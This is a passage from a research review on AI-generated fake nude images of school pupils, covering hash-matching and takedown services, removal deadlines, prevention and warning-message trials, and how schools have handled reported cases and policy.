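Some descriptions give the limit as 30 rather than 31, but in practice the two limits are the same. A fingerprint normally has 128 ones and 128 zeros, because half the numbers lie above the median. If the first fingerprint has a 1 where the second has a 0, the second must have a 1 somewhere that the first has a 0. Differences therefore come in pairs, so a distance of 31 should not occur.

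Unrelated pictures are very unlikely to match. If each bit were a coin toss, the distance would average 128 with a standard deviation of 8, so 31 would be about 12 standard deviations below the average. Real pictures are less random, since many share a layout such as a face in front of a plain wall, so accidental matches will be more common than this calculation implies.

Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested the software for the Australian Federal Police on 225,887 abuse images from ten investigations. After they converted each image to another file format, 99.96 percent still matched the original, so the software missed only about 90. In nearly 95 percent of cases the fingerprint did not change. Moderate shrinking also made little difference, but the software missed many copies with substantial edits.

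That weakness probably matters less in a school than on a forum. A pupil who forwards a picture usually doesn't edit it. The app may compress it, but PDQ handles that kind of change best. Traders who expect checks have a reason to alter images more.

SWGfL's *The Take It Down Act Comes into Force* (2026) notes that the Act does not prescribe a technology for finding copies. Its effect therefore depends on how platforms interpret "identical". A platform that looks only for byte-for-byte matches would miss a copy that another app had compressed.

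### The services that share hashes

Three services let a victim submit a hash of a picture once for many platforms, instead of reporting the picture to each of them. NCMEC's Take It Down covers images of people under 18. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, runs StopNCII for adults. In Britain, under-18s can also use Report Remove, which the Internet Watch Foundation runs with Childline, a children's helpline.

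*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) examined how the Take It Down service works. The user selects a picture on her phone or computer, which calculates a PDQ hash. The picture never leaves the device. The service adds the hash to a list for participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and several adult sites.

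In 2023 the service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes. These totals include real photographs as well as fakes, and reports from adults about pictures from their childhood. Thorn's 2025 survey suggests that 4 percent of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, or about 840,000 teenagers, know of a fake nude of themselves. Even if every report in 2023 had come from one of them, the service would have reached about one in 17. This is a rough estimate, because the survey and the reports are from different years and some of these fakes never went online, but it suggests that few of the teenagers who could use the service do.

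Measuring what the service achieved requires the number of uploads that platforms blocked because of it, not just the number of hashes. Platforms have these numbers in their logs, but no such count seems to be public for either of the two services that children use. A list of 89,000 hashes would be a great success if it blocked 500,000 uploads, but if it blocked 200, the pictures were probably circulating somewhere else, or not at all. SWGfL's account of the Act describes how StopNCII works but gives no figures for matches.

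Hashing on the user's own device protects her privacy, but it also prevents anyone at the service from seeing the picture. Someone could submit the hash of a lawful photograph, so platforms need to look at matches before treating them as abuse. Hashes are also less anonymous than users might think. Hawkes and colleagues found that the Take It Down site assured users that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. They then recovered rough likenesses, including hair colour and face shape, from hashes of celebrity portraits. A rough likeness is far less harmful than the picture, and a victim whose fake is spreading is still better off submitting its hash. But the services should guard their hash lists about as carefully as they would guard the images, and they should stop promising children more privacy than hashing provides.

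### Copies that matching misses

Each new fake needs its own entry on the hash list. If a boy's fake is removed, he can make another from a different photograph, and its hash won't match any entry. Removal requests have the same problem, according to Techdirt, because the victim has to send a new one for each variant.

Two fakes made from the *same* photograph may share a face, pose and background, so their hashes could be close enough to match, which would help the victim. But a fake could also match the original photograph, and a platform might then block a girl's own holiday picture. Nobody seems to have published a test of either possibility. Researchers could test both without making nude images, by editing photographs of consenting adults to change their clothes or show them in swimwear.

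Encrypted chats are a larger gap. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipients can read a message, so the company running the service cannot compare the pictures in it with a list. Companies could check pictures on the phone before it encrypts them. Apple announced such a system for its cloud storage in 2021 and dropped it after privacy groups objected that a government could add other material to the list. Britain's Online Safety Act includes a power to require this kind of scanning, but the government has conceded that it is not yet technically feasible. The privacy objection is serious, and no school case resolves it. Without such scanning, though, hash-matching cannot detect images in the encrypted group chats where many classmates share them. Indicator also notes that messages in some private groups disappear before a victim can see them.

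The victim also has to know about the picture. To use the Take It Down service she needs the file, because her device calculates the hash from it. A girl who has only heard about a fake would have to ask a classmate to send it to her. Under the Act she needs only enough information for the platform to find the post, which is easier to get when the post is on a public site than when it is in a chat she has not joined. Schools and police could sometimes help. For example, officers who seize a phone could have hashes of the pictures on it added to the list for girls who do not yet know about them.

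These obstacles multiply. With invented figures for a school case, suppose that 70 percent of victims find out, 30 percent of those submit a hash, 80 percent of further sharing happens on participating platforms, half of that is unencrypted, and the software recognises 95 percent of the copies it checks:

0.70 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.08

Hash-matching would stop about 8 percent of further copies. Perfect matching software would raise this only to 8.4 percent, while persuading twice as many victims to submit a hash would raise it to 16 percent. Companies and researchers have put most of their effort into the software, although it was already the most reliable part of the process in 2019.

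### Does faster removal mean fewer viewers or less distress?

No published study seems to have linked the speed of removal to how many people saw a picture or how the person in it fared. The Michigan audit cannot do so because its posts had about eight views each and the team waited at least ten days before reporting them, leaving few views to prevent.

The 48-hour limit does not come from a measurement of harm either. In defending it as a benchmark, Li and colleagues cite research in which online information approached saturation within about 30 hours and popular hashtags lost attention after 17. These findings suggest that 48 hours is too slow to prevent most of the viewing. Suppose that a post collects 90 percent of its views in the first 30 hours and that interest fades at a steady rate. The share of views still to come *t* hours after posting is then

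0.1^(t ÷ 30)

If the victim finds the picture and reports it 12 hours after it goes up, the speed of the response has the following effect:

| Response | Hours after posting | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-matching blocks a copy at upload | 0 | 100% |
| Removal 2 hours after the report | 14 | 34% |
| Removal after 20 hours, X's average for copyright reports | 32 | 9% |
| Removal after 48 hours, the legal limit | 60 | 1% |

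The model is crude. A picture may spread through a class in an afternoon, while one on a pornography site may draw visitors through search engines for years. Removing the second kind of picture on day three, or removing it from Google's results, prevents nearly all the harm still to come. The deadline is therefore likely to reduce long-term exposure more than it reduces the first wave of viewers. Long-term exposure matters because, as Techdirt notes, victims fear that anyone who looks up their name will find the picture. But in a school, the first viewers are classmates whom the girl has to keep seeing.

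Two changes would help the girl pictured more than a shorter removal deadline alone. Platforms could hide a picture as soon as someone reports it as a nude of a child and check it afterwards, since a mistaken report would hide the picture for only a few hours. They could also add its hash to the shared list at the same time, so that other platforms block later copies before they appear. Either change would work only on platforms that can access the picture.

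Researchers could measure the benefit of faster removal without delaying any removals, because platforms already handle requests at uneven speeds. A request that arrives on a Friday night may wait longer than one that arrives on a Tuesday morning, for reasons unrelated to the picture. Researchers could compare how many views pictures received after requests made at these different times to estimate how much exposure an extra day causes. With the victims' consent, a survey some months later could measure the effect on distress and school attendance. Simply comparing fast and slow removals would mislead, because moderators may deal first with the pictures that are spreading fastest, which would make quick removal look harmful.

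## Controlled trials of education and prevention programmes

Lessons might persuade pupils not to make fake intimate images, which platforms can remove only after they are made. The first programme tested against AI-generated intimate images changed what adults and university students believed and, in part, what they said they would do. No trial seems to have followed school pupils to see whether fewer of them made fakes. The nearest evidence comes from school programmes against bullying and dating violence, which have modest effects on average, and from warnings shown to people looking for abusive material.

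### The Cork experiments

Deepfakes/Real Harms is a free online lesson that takes about ten minutes. University College Cork's *Deepfakes/Real Harms Toolkit* describes the lesson's three stories. In the first, someone fakes a romantic film scene showing two friends as a joke and posts it in a group chat, and the humiliated friends leave the chat. In the second, a man makes sexual fakes of a woman he has known for years and thinks this is harmless because he shows them to nobody, until she finds out. In the third, people share a fake video mocking a celebrity, who later describes how much it hurt.

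Participants write at least 15 words about each story, such as an apology to one of the friends or a message telling the man why the woman is upset. They then see a few facts, including that a man in Britain went to prison for using deepfakes to make abuse images of children for his own use.

The lesson ends with six statements that the researchers call myths. Three are that fakes are harmless if they are jokes, if nobody believes them, or if nobody posts them online. The other three are that celebrities are fair targets, that some people deserve it more than others, and that making fakes is fine where the law does not punish it. In tests on 1,080 people, *The Development and Validation of the Deepfake Myth Acceptance Scale (DMAS)* found a moderate correlation between agreeing with these statements and having watched, shared or made fakes, or intending to. This correlation is the main reason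 to expect that changing the beliefs would change behaviour. But the beliefs may also follow the behaviour, because someone who has made a fake has a motive to decide afterwards that it was harmless.

Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake/Real Harms*, tested the lesson in three preregistered experiments with 1,628 participants. Belief in the myths fell. Intentions to watch, share or create fakes fell only in part, and only the drop in intentions to watch was still evident at follow-ups between one week and one month later. Some of the tests used groups more likely to offend. *Designing Responsibly To Stop Deepfake Abuse Perpetration* (Twomey) describes the higher-risk group as men aged 18 to 45 who have watched online pornography.

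University College Cork's *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026) calls the fall in myth belief significant but gives no figure for its size. If participants were split evenly across the three experiments and between two groups in each, every group had about 270 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiments could easily have missed smaller effects on sharing and creating.

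Those two intentions may also have been too low at the start to fall much. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of more than 7,000 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Eighteen percent had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, but only 3.2 percent had made, shared or threatened to share one. If nearly everyone already says they would never make a fake, even an excellent lesson can hardly lower the average. Reducing the number of people who want to view fakes would still be worthwhile, because a boy who makes them to impress his friends has less reason to do so if his friends don't want to see them.

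The participants were adults, including a large sample of university students. University College Cork's *Our Intervention* promises a trial with secondary pupils "in the near future". The stories would need rewriting for 13-year-olds, because none is set in a school.

### Why a stated intention is weak evidence

The six questionnaire statements closely repeat the lesson. The first story ends with the message that a fake made as a joke can still do harm, and a few minutes later participants answer whether fakes are harmless when they are jokes. Participants who remember the right answer improve their scores without changing their minds. Asking again after a month reduces this problem, but they may still remember what the researchers hoped to hear.

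Even sincere answers may not predict what boys do in the situations where they make these images. Someone who has just written an apology to an imaginary friend is calm, alone and thinking about the victim, while a boy whose friends dare him to use an app may be none of these. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, based on interviews with 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia, explains the conduct partly through "techniques of neutralization", the excuses that let people break a rule they accept. Most of the teenagers in Thorn's surveys already thought that fake nudes harm the person in them, so lessons need to weaken these excuses.

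Edith Cowan University's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation* reports that, in a survey of 213 heterosexual men, participants were more willing to make a fake of a celebrity than of someone they knew. If a trial's participants are asked only about making fakes in general, a large improvement could therefore come mostly from men becoming less willing to make fakes of celebrities.

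Research on sexual violence gives the strongest reason for caution. *Preventing Sexual Violence* (Porat, Gantman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 298 evaluations of prevention programmes conducted between 1985 and 2018. Most programmes tried to change attitudes, beliefs and knowledge, as the Cork lesson does, and had moderate success, but the review found no evidence that they reduced assaults (Association for Psychological Science, *Programs to Prevent Sexual Violence Show No Evidence of Curbing Assaults*). The Cork lesson may still work, since not making a picture may be easier than changing how one behaves with a partner, but a fall in myth belief is poor evidence of fewer victims.

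An average score can also hide whether a lesson changed the pupils most likely to make a fake. Suppose 100 pupils rate their intention to make one from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). Eighty-eight answer 1, ten curious pupils answer 2, and two likely makers answer 6, for an average of 1.20. A lesson that brings all ten curious pupils down to 1 lowers the average to 1.10, but so does a lesson that brings only the two likely makers down to 1. The second lesson may have prevented every fake in the group and the first none, so researchers should report how many people remain at the top of the scale as well as the average.

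A small effect can still be worthwhile if the lesson is short. In a country with a million teenagers, 2 percent of whom would otherwise make a fake, a ten-minute lesson that stopped one in 20 of those 20,000 would mean 1,000 fewer teenagers making fakes.

### What worked against bullying and dating violence

School trials on related conduct, such as bullying, are indirect evidence, but they have measured behaviour, not just intentions. *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* (Gaffney, Ttofi and Farrington, 2021) combined 100 evaluations that compared pupils in an anti-bullying programme with pupils outside it. The programmes reduced bullying perpetration by about 18 to 19 percent and victimisation by 15 to 16 percent.

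The percentages come from odds ratios, 1.309 for bullying others and 1.244 for being bullied. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 25 percent of pupils in ordinary schools bully others, the odds are 25 ÷ 75, or 0.333. Dividing by 1.309 gives odds of 0.255 in programme schools, so 20.3 percent of their pupils bully others, a relative fall of 19 percent.

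Results varied widely, and about three-quarters of the variation was beyond what chance would produce. The evaluations covered only face-to-face bullying and relied largely on pupils' reports, so some of the improvement may reflect a change in what pupils reported rather than in the bullying itself. Effects are also smaller in stricter trials. *Effects of ACT Out! Social Issue Theater on Social-Emotional Competence and Bullying*, a trial of a theatre programme, cites an analysis limited to rigorous randomised trials, in which victimisation fell by 0.09 standard deviations, compared with about 0.12 when Gaffney and colleagues' odds ratio is converted to the same scale. It also cites a 14 to 15 percent fall in cyberbullying victimisation, which is closer to fake nudes than face-to-face bullying is. In another review, only 8 of 65 programmes had been evaluated more than once.

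Dating-violence programmes are closer still to the problem because they deal with sexual conduct between pupils. *Protocol for pilot cluster RCT of project respect*, the plan for a British school trial, cites two major reviews that found effects on knowledge and attitudes but none on behaviour. Sexual-violence prevention shows the same pattern. Two American programmes had better results.

Safe Dates gave pupils aged 13 to 15 ten sessions on gender roles, handling conflict and seeking help, along with drama and poster activities. In a trial that assigned whole schools at random, it reduced perpetration. Shifting Boundaries was tested on 2,665 pupils aged 10 to 15. One part was a six-session course on the law, gender roles and healthy relationships. In the other, pupils mapped the places in the school building where they felt unsafe, the school put more staff there, and it could issue its own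 orders to keep one pupil away from another.

According to *A 10 year (2011-2021) systematic review of teen dating violence prevention programs*, pupils in schools with the building measures reported less sexual victimisation six months later. Sexual violence by peers also fell in schools that had the building measures alone, so a school could reduce offending without first using lessons to change pupils' beliefs. The same review includes a Spanish trial of 1,423 pupils in which a school programme reduced sexual and severe physical violence between dating partners, also at six-month follow-up.

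Successful programmes often worked at several levels at once. *What Works in Violence Prevention Among Young People?* describes one that combined new rules with work at the individual, class and school levels, one that used video and role-play to teach pupils to understand other people's emotions, and one that used peer support groups and conflict management. *What Works for Whom in School-Based Anti-bullying Interventions?* explains that empathy for victims, the core of the Cork lesson, is usually only one part of an anti-bullying package. Schools did not choose these features at random, so this does not show that a longer or broader programme would work better against fakes, but it suggests that a single ten-minute session is a starting point.

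The building measures do not transfer directly, because fake nudes spread on phones, in group chats that teachers cannot patrol. The nearest equivalent may be a staff member whom students know to report to, plus a rule that keeps whoever made the image away from the girl it depicts.

Lessons can also cause harm. In one review of 16 bullying evaluations, three showed small improvements in pupils aged 15 and over, while five had mixed results that included harmful effects. A lesson about fake nudes could backfire by telling some boys for the first time how easy the tools are to use.

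### Warnings at the moment of the search

An on-screen warning reaches a boy while he is looking for a tool to make intimate images, whereas a school lesson may come months before he opens one. Researchers can also record what he does after seeing the warning instead of asking him.

The trial closest to this subject, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), used a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. It randomly assigned 528 men aged 18 to 32 who were trying to enter the site to go straight to the landing page, to first see a text warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal, or to first see the same text with an animation.

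| What the men saw first | Share who then tried to enter |
|---|---|
| No warning | 60% |
| Text warning | 43% |
| Text warning with animation | 38% |

If the three groups were about equal, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 17 points, but it could easily produce the 5-point gap between the two warnings. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the men were responding to what they thought was a real offer. However, any of them could have gone to another site, so the result is not evidence that they gave up altogether.

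Two much larger field tests involve people who searched for child sexual abuse material. Google has shown such users a warning since 2013, and in February 2025 it replaced a message about reporting illegal content with one about the consequences of searching and where to get confidential help. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that got the new message with about 372,000 in comparison countries where Google showed no warning. They subtracted the change in the comparison countries from the change in the nine to cancel out events affecting both. For every 1,000 sessions, 38 fewer included a repeat search than would have under the old message.

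That figure is the gain from better wording, and the effect of having a warning at all could be larger. It covers only the same session on the same search engine. Several of the researchers work for Google. A check limited to European countries found a reduction of 5.6 points, but a check comparing different languages within the same countries failed because the groups' trends already differed. Only 0.73 percent of sessions included a click on a link to a helpline or similar service, though that is still about 5,000 clicks in the sample.

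Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, tested the wording of warnings on a dark-web search engine that already blocked abusive searches. Over 140 days, 3.1 million searches set off a warning. On seven of those days, the site showed one of nine messages at random. A neutral message led to a click on a help link 12.2 percent of the time. The best message, which said that searching for and viewing abusive images adds to the harm to children, raised the odds of a click by 76 percent, to a rate of roughly 20 percent. After the warning page was redesigned, the overall click rate rose from 8.73 to 15.67 percent, though a simpler layout probably explains part of that increase.

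The new wording produced more clicks for help but no measurable drop in the share of searches that set off a warning, so researchers should not treat the two outcomes as interchangeable. The site had already cut such searches by more than half since 2017, which may have left less room for improvement.

The experiment also shows that people can be wrong about which message will work. In an earlier survey, participants expected messages about relieving distress and taking control to bring the most people to help, but on the live site the distress messages had the smallest effect of the eight. Self-reports after the event can also make a warning look more effective than it was. In Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026), three in four searchers who had seen a warning said they had reflected on *or* changed their behaviour, which could include people who reflected but did not change.

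Umbach and colleagues evaluated a chatbot that warned users who searched for abuse material on a large pornography site. They report that 82 percent of the warned users did not search for it again in that session. Some would have stopped without the warning, so its effect is smaller than 82 percent.

None of these studies tested people who were searching for a nudify tool. A search engine could do this by showing a warning to a random half of the people who search for one, then counting repeat searches and clicks through to the tools. This would also test eSafety's idea that a little friction deters casual users.

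### The school trial that is missing

A trial in schools would have to assign whole schools at random, because pupils who take the lesson share group chats with those who do not. Schools in the comparison group would keep their usual online-safety teaching and get the new lesson a year later. All pupils would answer a survey before the lesson, a month after it and a year after it. The one-month survey would allow a comparison with the Cork results. In the one-year survey, the question about "the past 12 months" would cover exactly the period since the lesson.

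The survey should ask pupils separately whether they have made a fake nude of a real person, whether they have asked for, saved or forwarded one, and whether they know of one depicting them. It should ask those depicted whether they told an adult and whether they missed school, since a lesson might help victims without reducing their number.

Pupils who admit making a fake intimate image of a classmate may be admitting to a crime, so their answers must be anonymous. Because the trials compare schools, researchers do not need to match each pupil's first and last surveys, and can leave out names and linking codes. They can also keep teachers from seeing the screens.

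The trial would also have to be large. Pupils in one school resemble each other, so 200 from one school carry less information than 200 from different schools. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the required sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of pupils surveyed per school and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 200 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is 2.99. The table applies it to the sample sizes calculated earlier for two groups at 80 percent power. The rates for a single year are assumptions.

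| What pupils report for the past year | Comparison schools | Programme schools | Schools needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a fake | 2% | 1% | 35 |
| Made a fake | 2% | 1.6% | 259 |
| Made, asked for, saved or forwarded one | 6% | 3% | 12 |

A trial would need 70 schools and 14,000 pupils to detect a halving in the number of pupils who make these images. To detect a reduction of a fifth, about what anti-bullying programmes achieve, it would need more than 500 schools, so a trial of ordinary size could miss an effect of that size. The combined measure is more practical, but researchers would also have to report its parts separately, because the total could fall even if just as many pupils were still making images.

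A ρ of 0.01 may also be too low, because one boy can target dozens of girls in the same school. At 0.05, the first row would need 126 schools per group. A pilot in a few schools could estimate ρ and test whether head teachers accept random assignment. If a government plans to introduce a lesson everywhere, it could enrol enough schools at little extra cost by drawing lots to decide which start this year and which start next year.

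The lesson itself could distort pupils' answers. Those who have taken it may be less willing to admit making a fake and more likely to discover that someone has made one of them. If reports of making fakes fell by half while reports of being depicted stayed the same, the researchers should first suspect that makers had stopped admitting it. Before the trial, they should decide how to interpret such a result and register that decision with the rest of the plan.

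## School cases and staff studies: discipline, reporting and support

Most of what researchers know about how schools handle fake nudes comes from press reports, lawsuits and interviews with staff. These sources support acting on the first report more strongly than they support any particular punishment. They describe schools that were slow to act or could not find the pictures, and one that expelled a girl shown in the pictures.

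### Four cases compared

In the Louisiana case, the girl reported the images and fought with the boy on the same day. Lawyers for her family say that she told staff about the images on 26 August 2025 and that staff would not let her call her parents, according to Newser's *Teen Victim of Fake Nudes Ends Up Getting Expelled* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the girls asked a guidance counsellor for help, then the sheriff's deputy assigned to the school. Pupils were sharing the pictures on an app that deletes messages seconds after someone views them, so the adults could not find the pictures, and the principal doubted they existed. Boys were passing the pictures around on the bus home, and the girl hit one of them.

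Somebody posted a video of the fight on Facebook. Straight Arrow News' *How deepfake nudes of a Louisiana teen led to her expulsion* quotes a joint statement in which the sheriff and the school superintendent described public outrage and calls for the school to hold those involved accountable. The school expelled the girl, and the school board upheld the decision. The boy moved to another school. Adults could watch the fight repeatedly, but none had seen the fakes, which probably largely explains whom the school punished first.

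The Pennsylvania case, in which prosecutors charged two boys over images of about 60 girls, shows what may follow when a school does not act on a tip. O'Brien (2026), in *Pa. school sued over deepfake nude images of students*, reported that families had sued the private school by June. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises the version of the complaint that 13 students and 18 parents filed on 23 November 2026. They allege that the school received an anonymous tip in November 2023 and neither reported it nor investigated it properly, and that the boys went on making images until at least May 2024, about 350 in all. No court has ruled on these claims, and the filing does not include the school's answer.

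Two other schools removed the pupils responsible. In Beverly Hills in February 2024, middle-school pupils shared fakes of 16 classmates, and the school expelled five pupils, according to Scientific American's *Teens Are Spreading Deepfake Nudes of One Another. It's No Joke*. In South Korea, a high-school student made and shared fakes of three classmates in May 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026) reports that police found the evidence on the student's phone and sent the case to prosecutors. The school violence committee, which decides discipline in such cases, ordered the student to transfer to another school.

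In the table, a dash marks something that the account leaves out.

| | Louisiana, 2025 | Pennsylvania, 2023–24 (as alleged) | Beverly Hills, 2024 | South Korea, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How staff learned | Girls told a counsellor | Anonymous tip | – | – |
| Speed of response | No effective action before the bus home | No proper investigation | – | Police finished within three months |
| What happened to the makers | Prosecutors charged two boys | Two boys pleaded guilty to 59 felony counts | School expelled five pupils | Transfer order and referral to prosecutors |
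| What happened to the victims | School expelled one | 13 are suing the school | – | – |
| Whether the images kept circulating | Yes, on the bus that day | Boys made more for at least six months | – | – |

All the dashes are in the Beverly Hills and South Korean columns. Accounts of the two schools that removed the students who made the images include the punishment and the number of victims, but not whether the girls felt safe afterwards or whether copies survived. Expulsion is easy to report and looks like a success if judged only by whether the school acted.

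### Why the known cases look so bad

Journalists have more reason to write about a school that handled a case badly than about one that handled it well. If a counsellor finds the boy within an hour, his parents take his phone, and the girl is back in class the next day, nobody is likely to call a newspaper. Suppose that 100 schools have a case, 80 handle it well and 20 badly, and the press covers 5 percent of the good responses and half of the bad ones. Readers would then see four good responses and ten bad ones, so 71 percent of the schools in the news would have handled their case badly, compared with 20 percent of all the schools.

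The accounts also come mostly from families and their lawyers, because privacy laws lead schools to withhold details of incidents, as Pfefferkorn notes. The detail about the phone call in Louisiana, for example, comes from the family's lawyers, and school staff may remember that afternoon differently.

Even a complete and fair account of one school could not show that the school's response caused the outcome. The images may stop circulating because the school expelled the maker, because the police deleted them or because pupils lost interest. To separate these explanations, researchers would need many cases, including ones where the school responded differently. A single case can still show that a particular failure is possible. The Louisiana case, for example, shows that a school can remove a victim before the boys are charged.

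### What teachers and heads report

Interviewing staff is one way to avoid the bias in press coverage. For *We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this* (Wei, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), University of Washington researchers interviewed 17 middle- and high-school teachers in ten states in July and August 2024. None knew of a case at their own school, though one suspected it was already happening, and most expected the problem to grow. They wanted better ways for pupils to report, more about consent in sex education and updated technology policies. They disagreed about what should happen to a pupil who makes such an image.

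Seventeen interviews are too few to show that cases were rare. If 16 percent of teachers knew of a case at their school, about one in 20 groups of 17 teachers would include no one who did. The researchers did not set out to measure how common cases are. They chose teachers for their views and recruited most of them through an online panel.

Larger surveys produce higher figures, but for broader questions. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) found that 40 percent of 1,316 high-school students and 29 percent of 1,006 teachers knew of a deepfake, sexual or not, of someone associated with their school. EdCal's *Survey*, in a newsletter for Californian school administrators, cites the group's explanation for such gaps, that adults never learn of many incidents. Part of the gap may also arise because the students were all in grades 9 to 12, while the teachers also came from grades 6 to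 8, where there may have been fewer deepfakes.

Almost one in four secondary teachers in England said a pupil at their school had made an AI-generated sexual image of a classmate, according to Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* (2026). The share of schools affected could be lower, because every teacher at a large school may hear of the same case, and large schools have more teachers and more pupils who might make an image.

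Lucas (2026), in *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images*, reports that 49 percent of 500 British head teachers had dealt with the misuse or manipulation of a pupil's image, or with a blackmail attempt that used one. The question covered misuse by strangers as well as classmates, and ordinary photographs as well as AI fakes. The survey came from a company that sells a safeguarding platform and would benefit from a high figure. It is still useful on preparation, since fewer than half of the heads said their process for getting consent to use pupils' photographs addressed deepfakes.

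The staff evidence is most consistent on how unprepared schools are. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) describes the Education Week Research Center's newest survey, in which many educators were not well versed in the risk of deepfakes. Two years earlier, the centre's survey of more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders found that more than half were somewhat or very concerned that students would make deepfakes of classmates or staff (Education Week, 2024). This concern alone does not seem to have led schools to prepare.

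Pfefferkorn found in interviews that teachers generally lacked training for these incidents and that schools tended to have no plan for them. Some schools acted slowly on tips, and some focused on discipline at the expense of the victims. Interviewees suggested that a few schools preferred to keep the matter quiet. But only one of the 52 interviewees was a teacher and none was a school leader, so these accounts come mostly from outside schools. Pfefferkorn also obtained records about five schools from four districts, but she had found those schools through news reports, so the records have the same bias as press coverage.

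### Illinois and the choices in a school policy

An Illinois law passed in July 2025 added making and distributing AI deepfakes to the state's definition of cyberbullying. It gave schools until 1 July 2026 to update their policies, set disciplinary measures and teach pupils about the misuse of AI. Banerji (2026), in *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes*, asked three principals what they had done to prepare.

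**Naming the conduct.** One principal added the words "artificial intelligence", "deepfakes" and "likeness" to the school's policy. Another left the policy unchanged, reasoning that "cyberbullying" already covered the conduct. Both approaches are probably legal, but the explicit wording is safer because the parents of a disciplined student cannot argue that the rule never mentioned what their child did. It also helps if the rule covers making the images as well as sharing them, because the Take It Down Act punishes publication, and Thorn's survey found that some people who made such images had never shown them to anyone.

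Almost every American state already requires schools to have a bullying policy, so calling the conduct bullying gives staff a procedure they know. But that procedure may lead them to treat a sexual image of a child as a quarrel between two pupils, to be settled in the principal's office.

**Sex-discrimination law.** Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in schools that receive federal money, covers sexual harassment. In 2024 the Department of Education issued regulations that treated sharing fake nudes without consent as sex-based harassment. A federal court struck them down in January 2025, and the department returned to its 2020 rules. Under these, a school must respond once any employee knows of the harassment, and it must offer the victim support even without a formal complaint. But the conduct must be severe, pervasive and objectively offensive, and it must occur in a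 setting the school substantially controls.

A victim who sues for damages must meet an even higher standard. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a school is liable for harassment by a pupil only if it knew and responded with deliberate indifference. This can reward a school for not finding out, so a policy that names a person to tell is valuable partly because it leaves the school less able to claim it did not know. Federal guidance is also an unreliable basis for a school's own rules. In December 2026 the department withdrew more than 100 guidance documents, including one on AI bias (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*).

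**Reporting to police or child protection.** In most states, school staff must report suspected child sexual abuse. Pfefferkorn explains that many hesitate when the image is fake because the legal definition of abuse includes using a child to produce sexual images, and a boy who alters a girl's photograph never involves her. According to the Scientific American essay, officials in one Seattle suburb decided that such images did not merit a report to the police because they were fake. Other schools that failed to report have faced police inquiries and lawsuits.

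Since September 2026, national guidance in England has told schools to treat an AI-generated sexual image of a child as a safeguarding incident, as they would a real photograph, so schools don't have to interpret the law themselves. American states could do the same with a one-sentence rule. A duty to report does not guarantee a good response, since the Louisiana girls had already told a sheriff's deputy, but it does stop a principal from deciding alone that an image does not exist because nobody has found it.

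**Handling the evidence.** Staff have to establish what happened without collecting the pictures, because federal law punishes possession of sexual images of children. An Illinois principal tells teachers whom to notify and to do so without looking at the material themselves. In *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*, Banerji (2026) describes another principal who has made an associate principal the contact for such reports. Existing policies on intimate images tell staff and pupils not to save or share them. Hollingsworth reports one trainer's advice to note who is spreading the image but download nothing.

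The Louisiana case shows the limit of this approach when pictures are deleted automatically. A school should therefore not require the image before it acts. It can record which pupils saw the picture, on whose phone and when, and several matching accounts should be enough to separate pupils while the police examine the phones. In the South Korean case, police found their evidence on the phone.

**Conduct off campus.** Boys often make these images at home and send them to private chats. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the power of American public schools to punish off-campus speech, but said they may still have reason to regulate serious bullying or harassment of particular individuals. A superintendent cited by Wei and colleagues was therefore too pessimistic in saying the school's "hands were tied" because the conduct had not happened directly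 on school grounds. The effects usually reach the school as well. In Louisiana, boys were passing the pictures around on a school bus.

**Support for the person depicted.** Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that a policy needs more than penalties. The group's model policy also covers whom to tell, what support the school will give, and where to find tools that remove images. The Illinois requirement, as Banerji describes it, covers definitions, discipline and teaching, so support depends on what each school chooses to add. Woelfel says the reaction of the first adult a pupil tells can affect how well the pupil recovers. Given how the Louisiana case began, support may matter more than the punishments in a policy, and it costs little. For example, a school could promise that any pupil who reports an image of herself may call her parents at once and will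 not have to share a bus or a classroom with the person she has accused.

Schools can also make fewer photographs of pupils available. After blackmailers took pictures from one British secondary school's website and turned them into abuse material, a British working group on online harms advised schools to remove identifiable images of pupils from their sites. This would do less to stop classmates, who can get pictures elsewhere. According to the Pennsylvania complaint, the boys used school photographs, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and video calls.

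### Expulsion, suspension and restorative meetings

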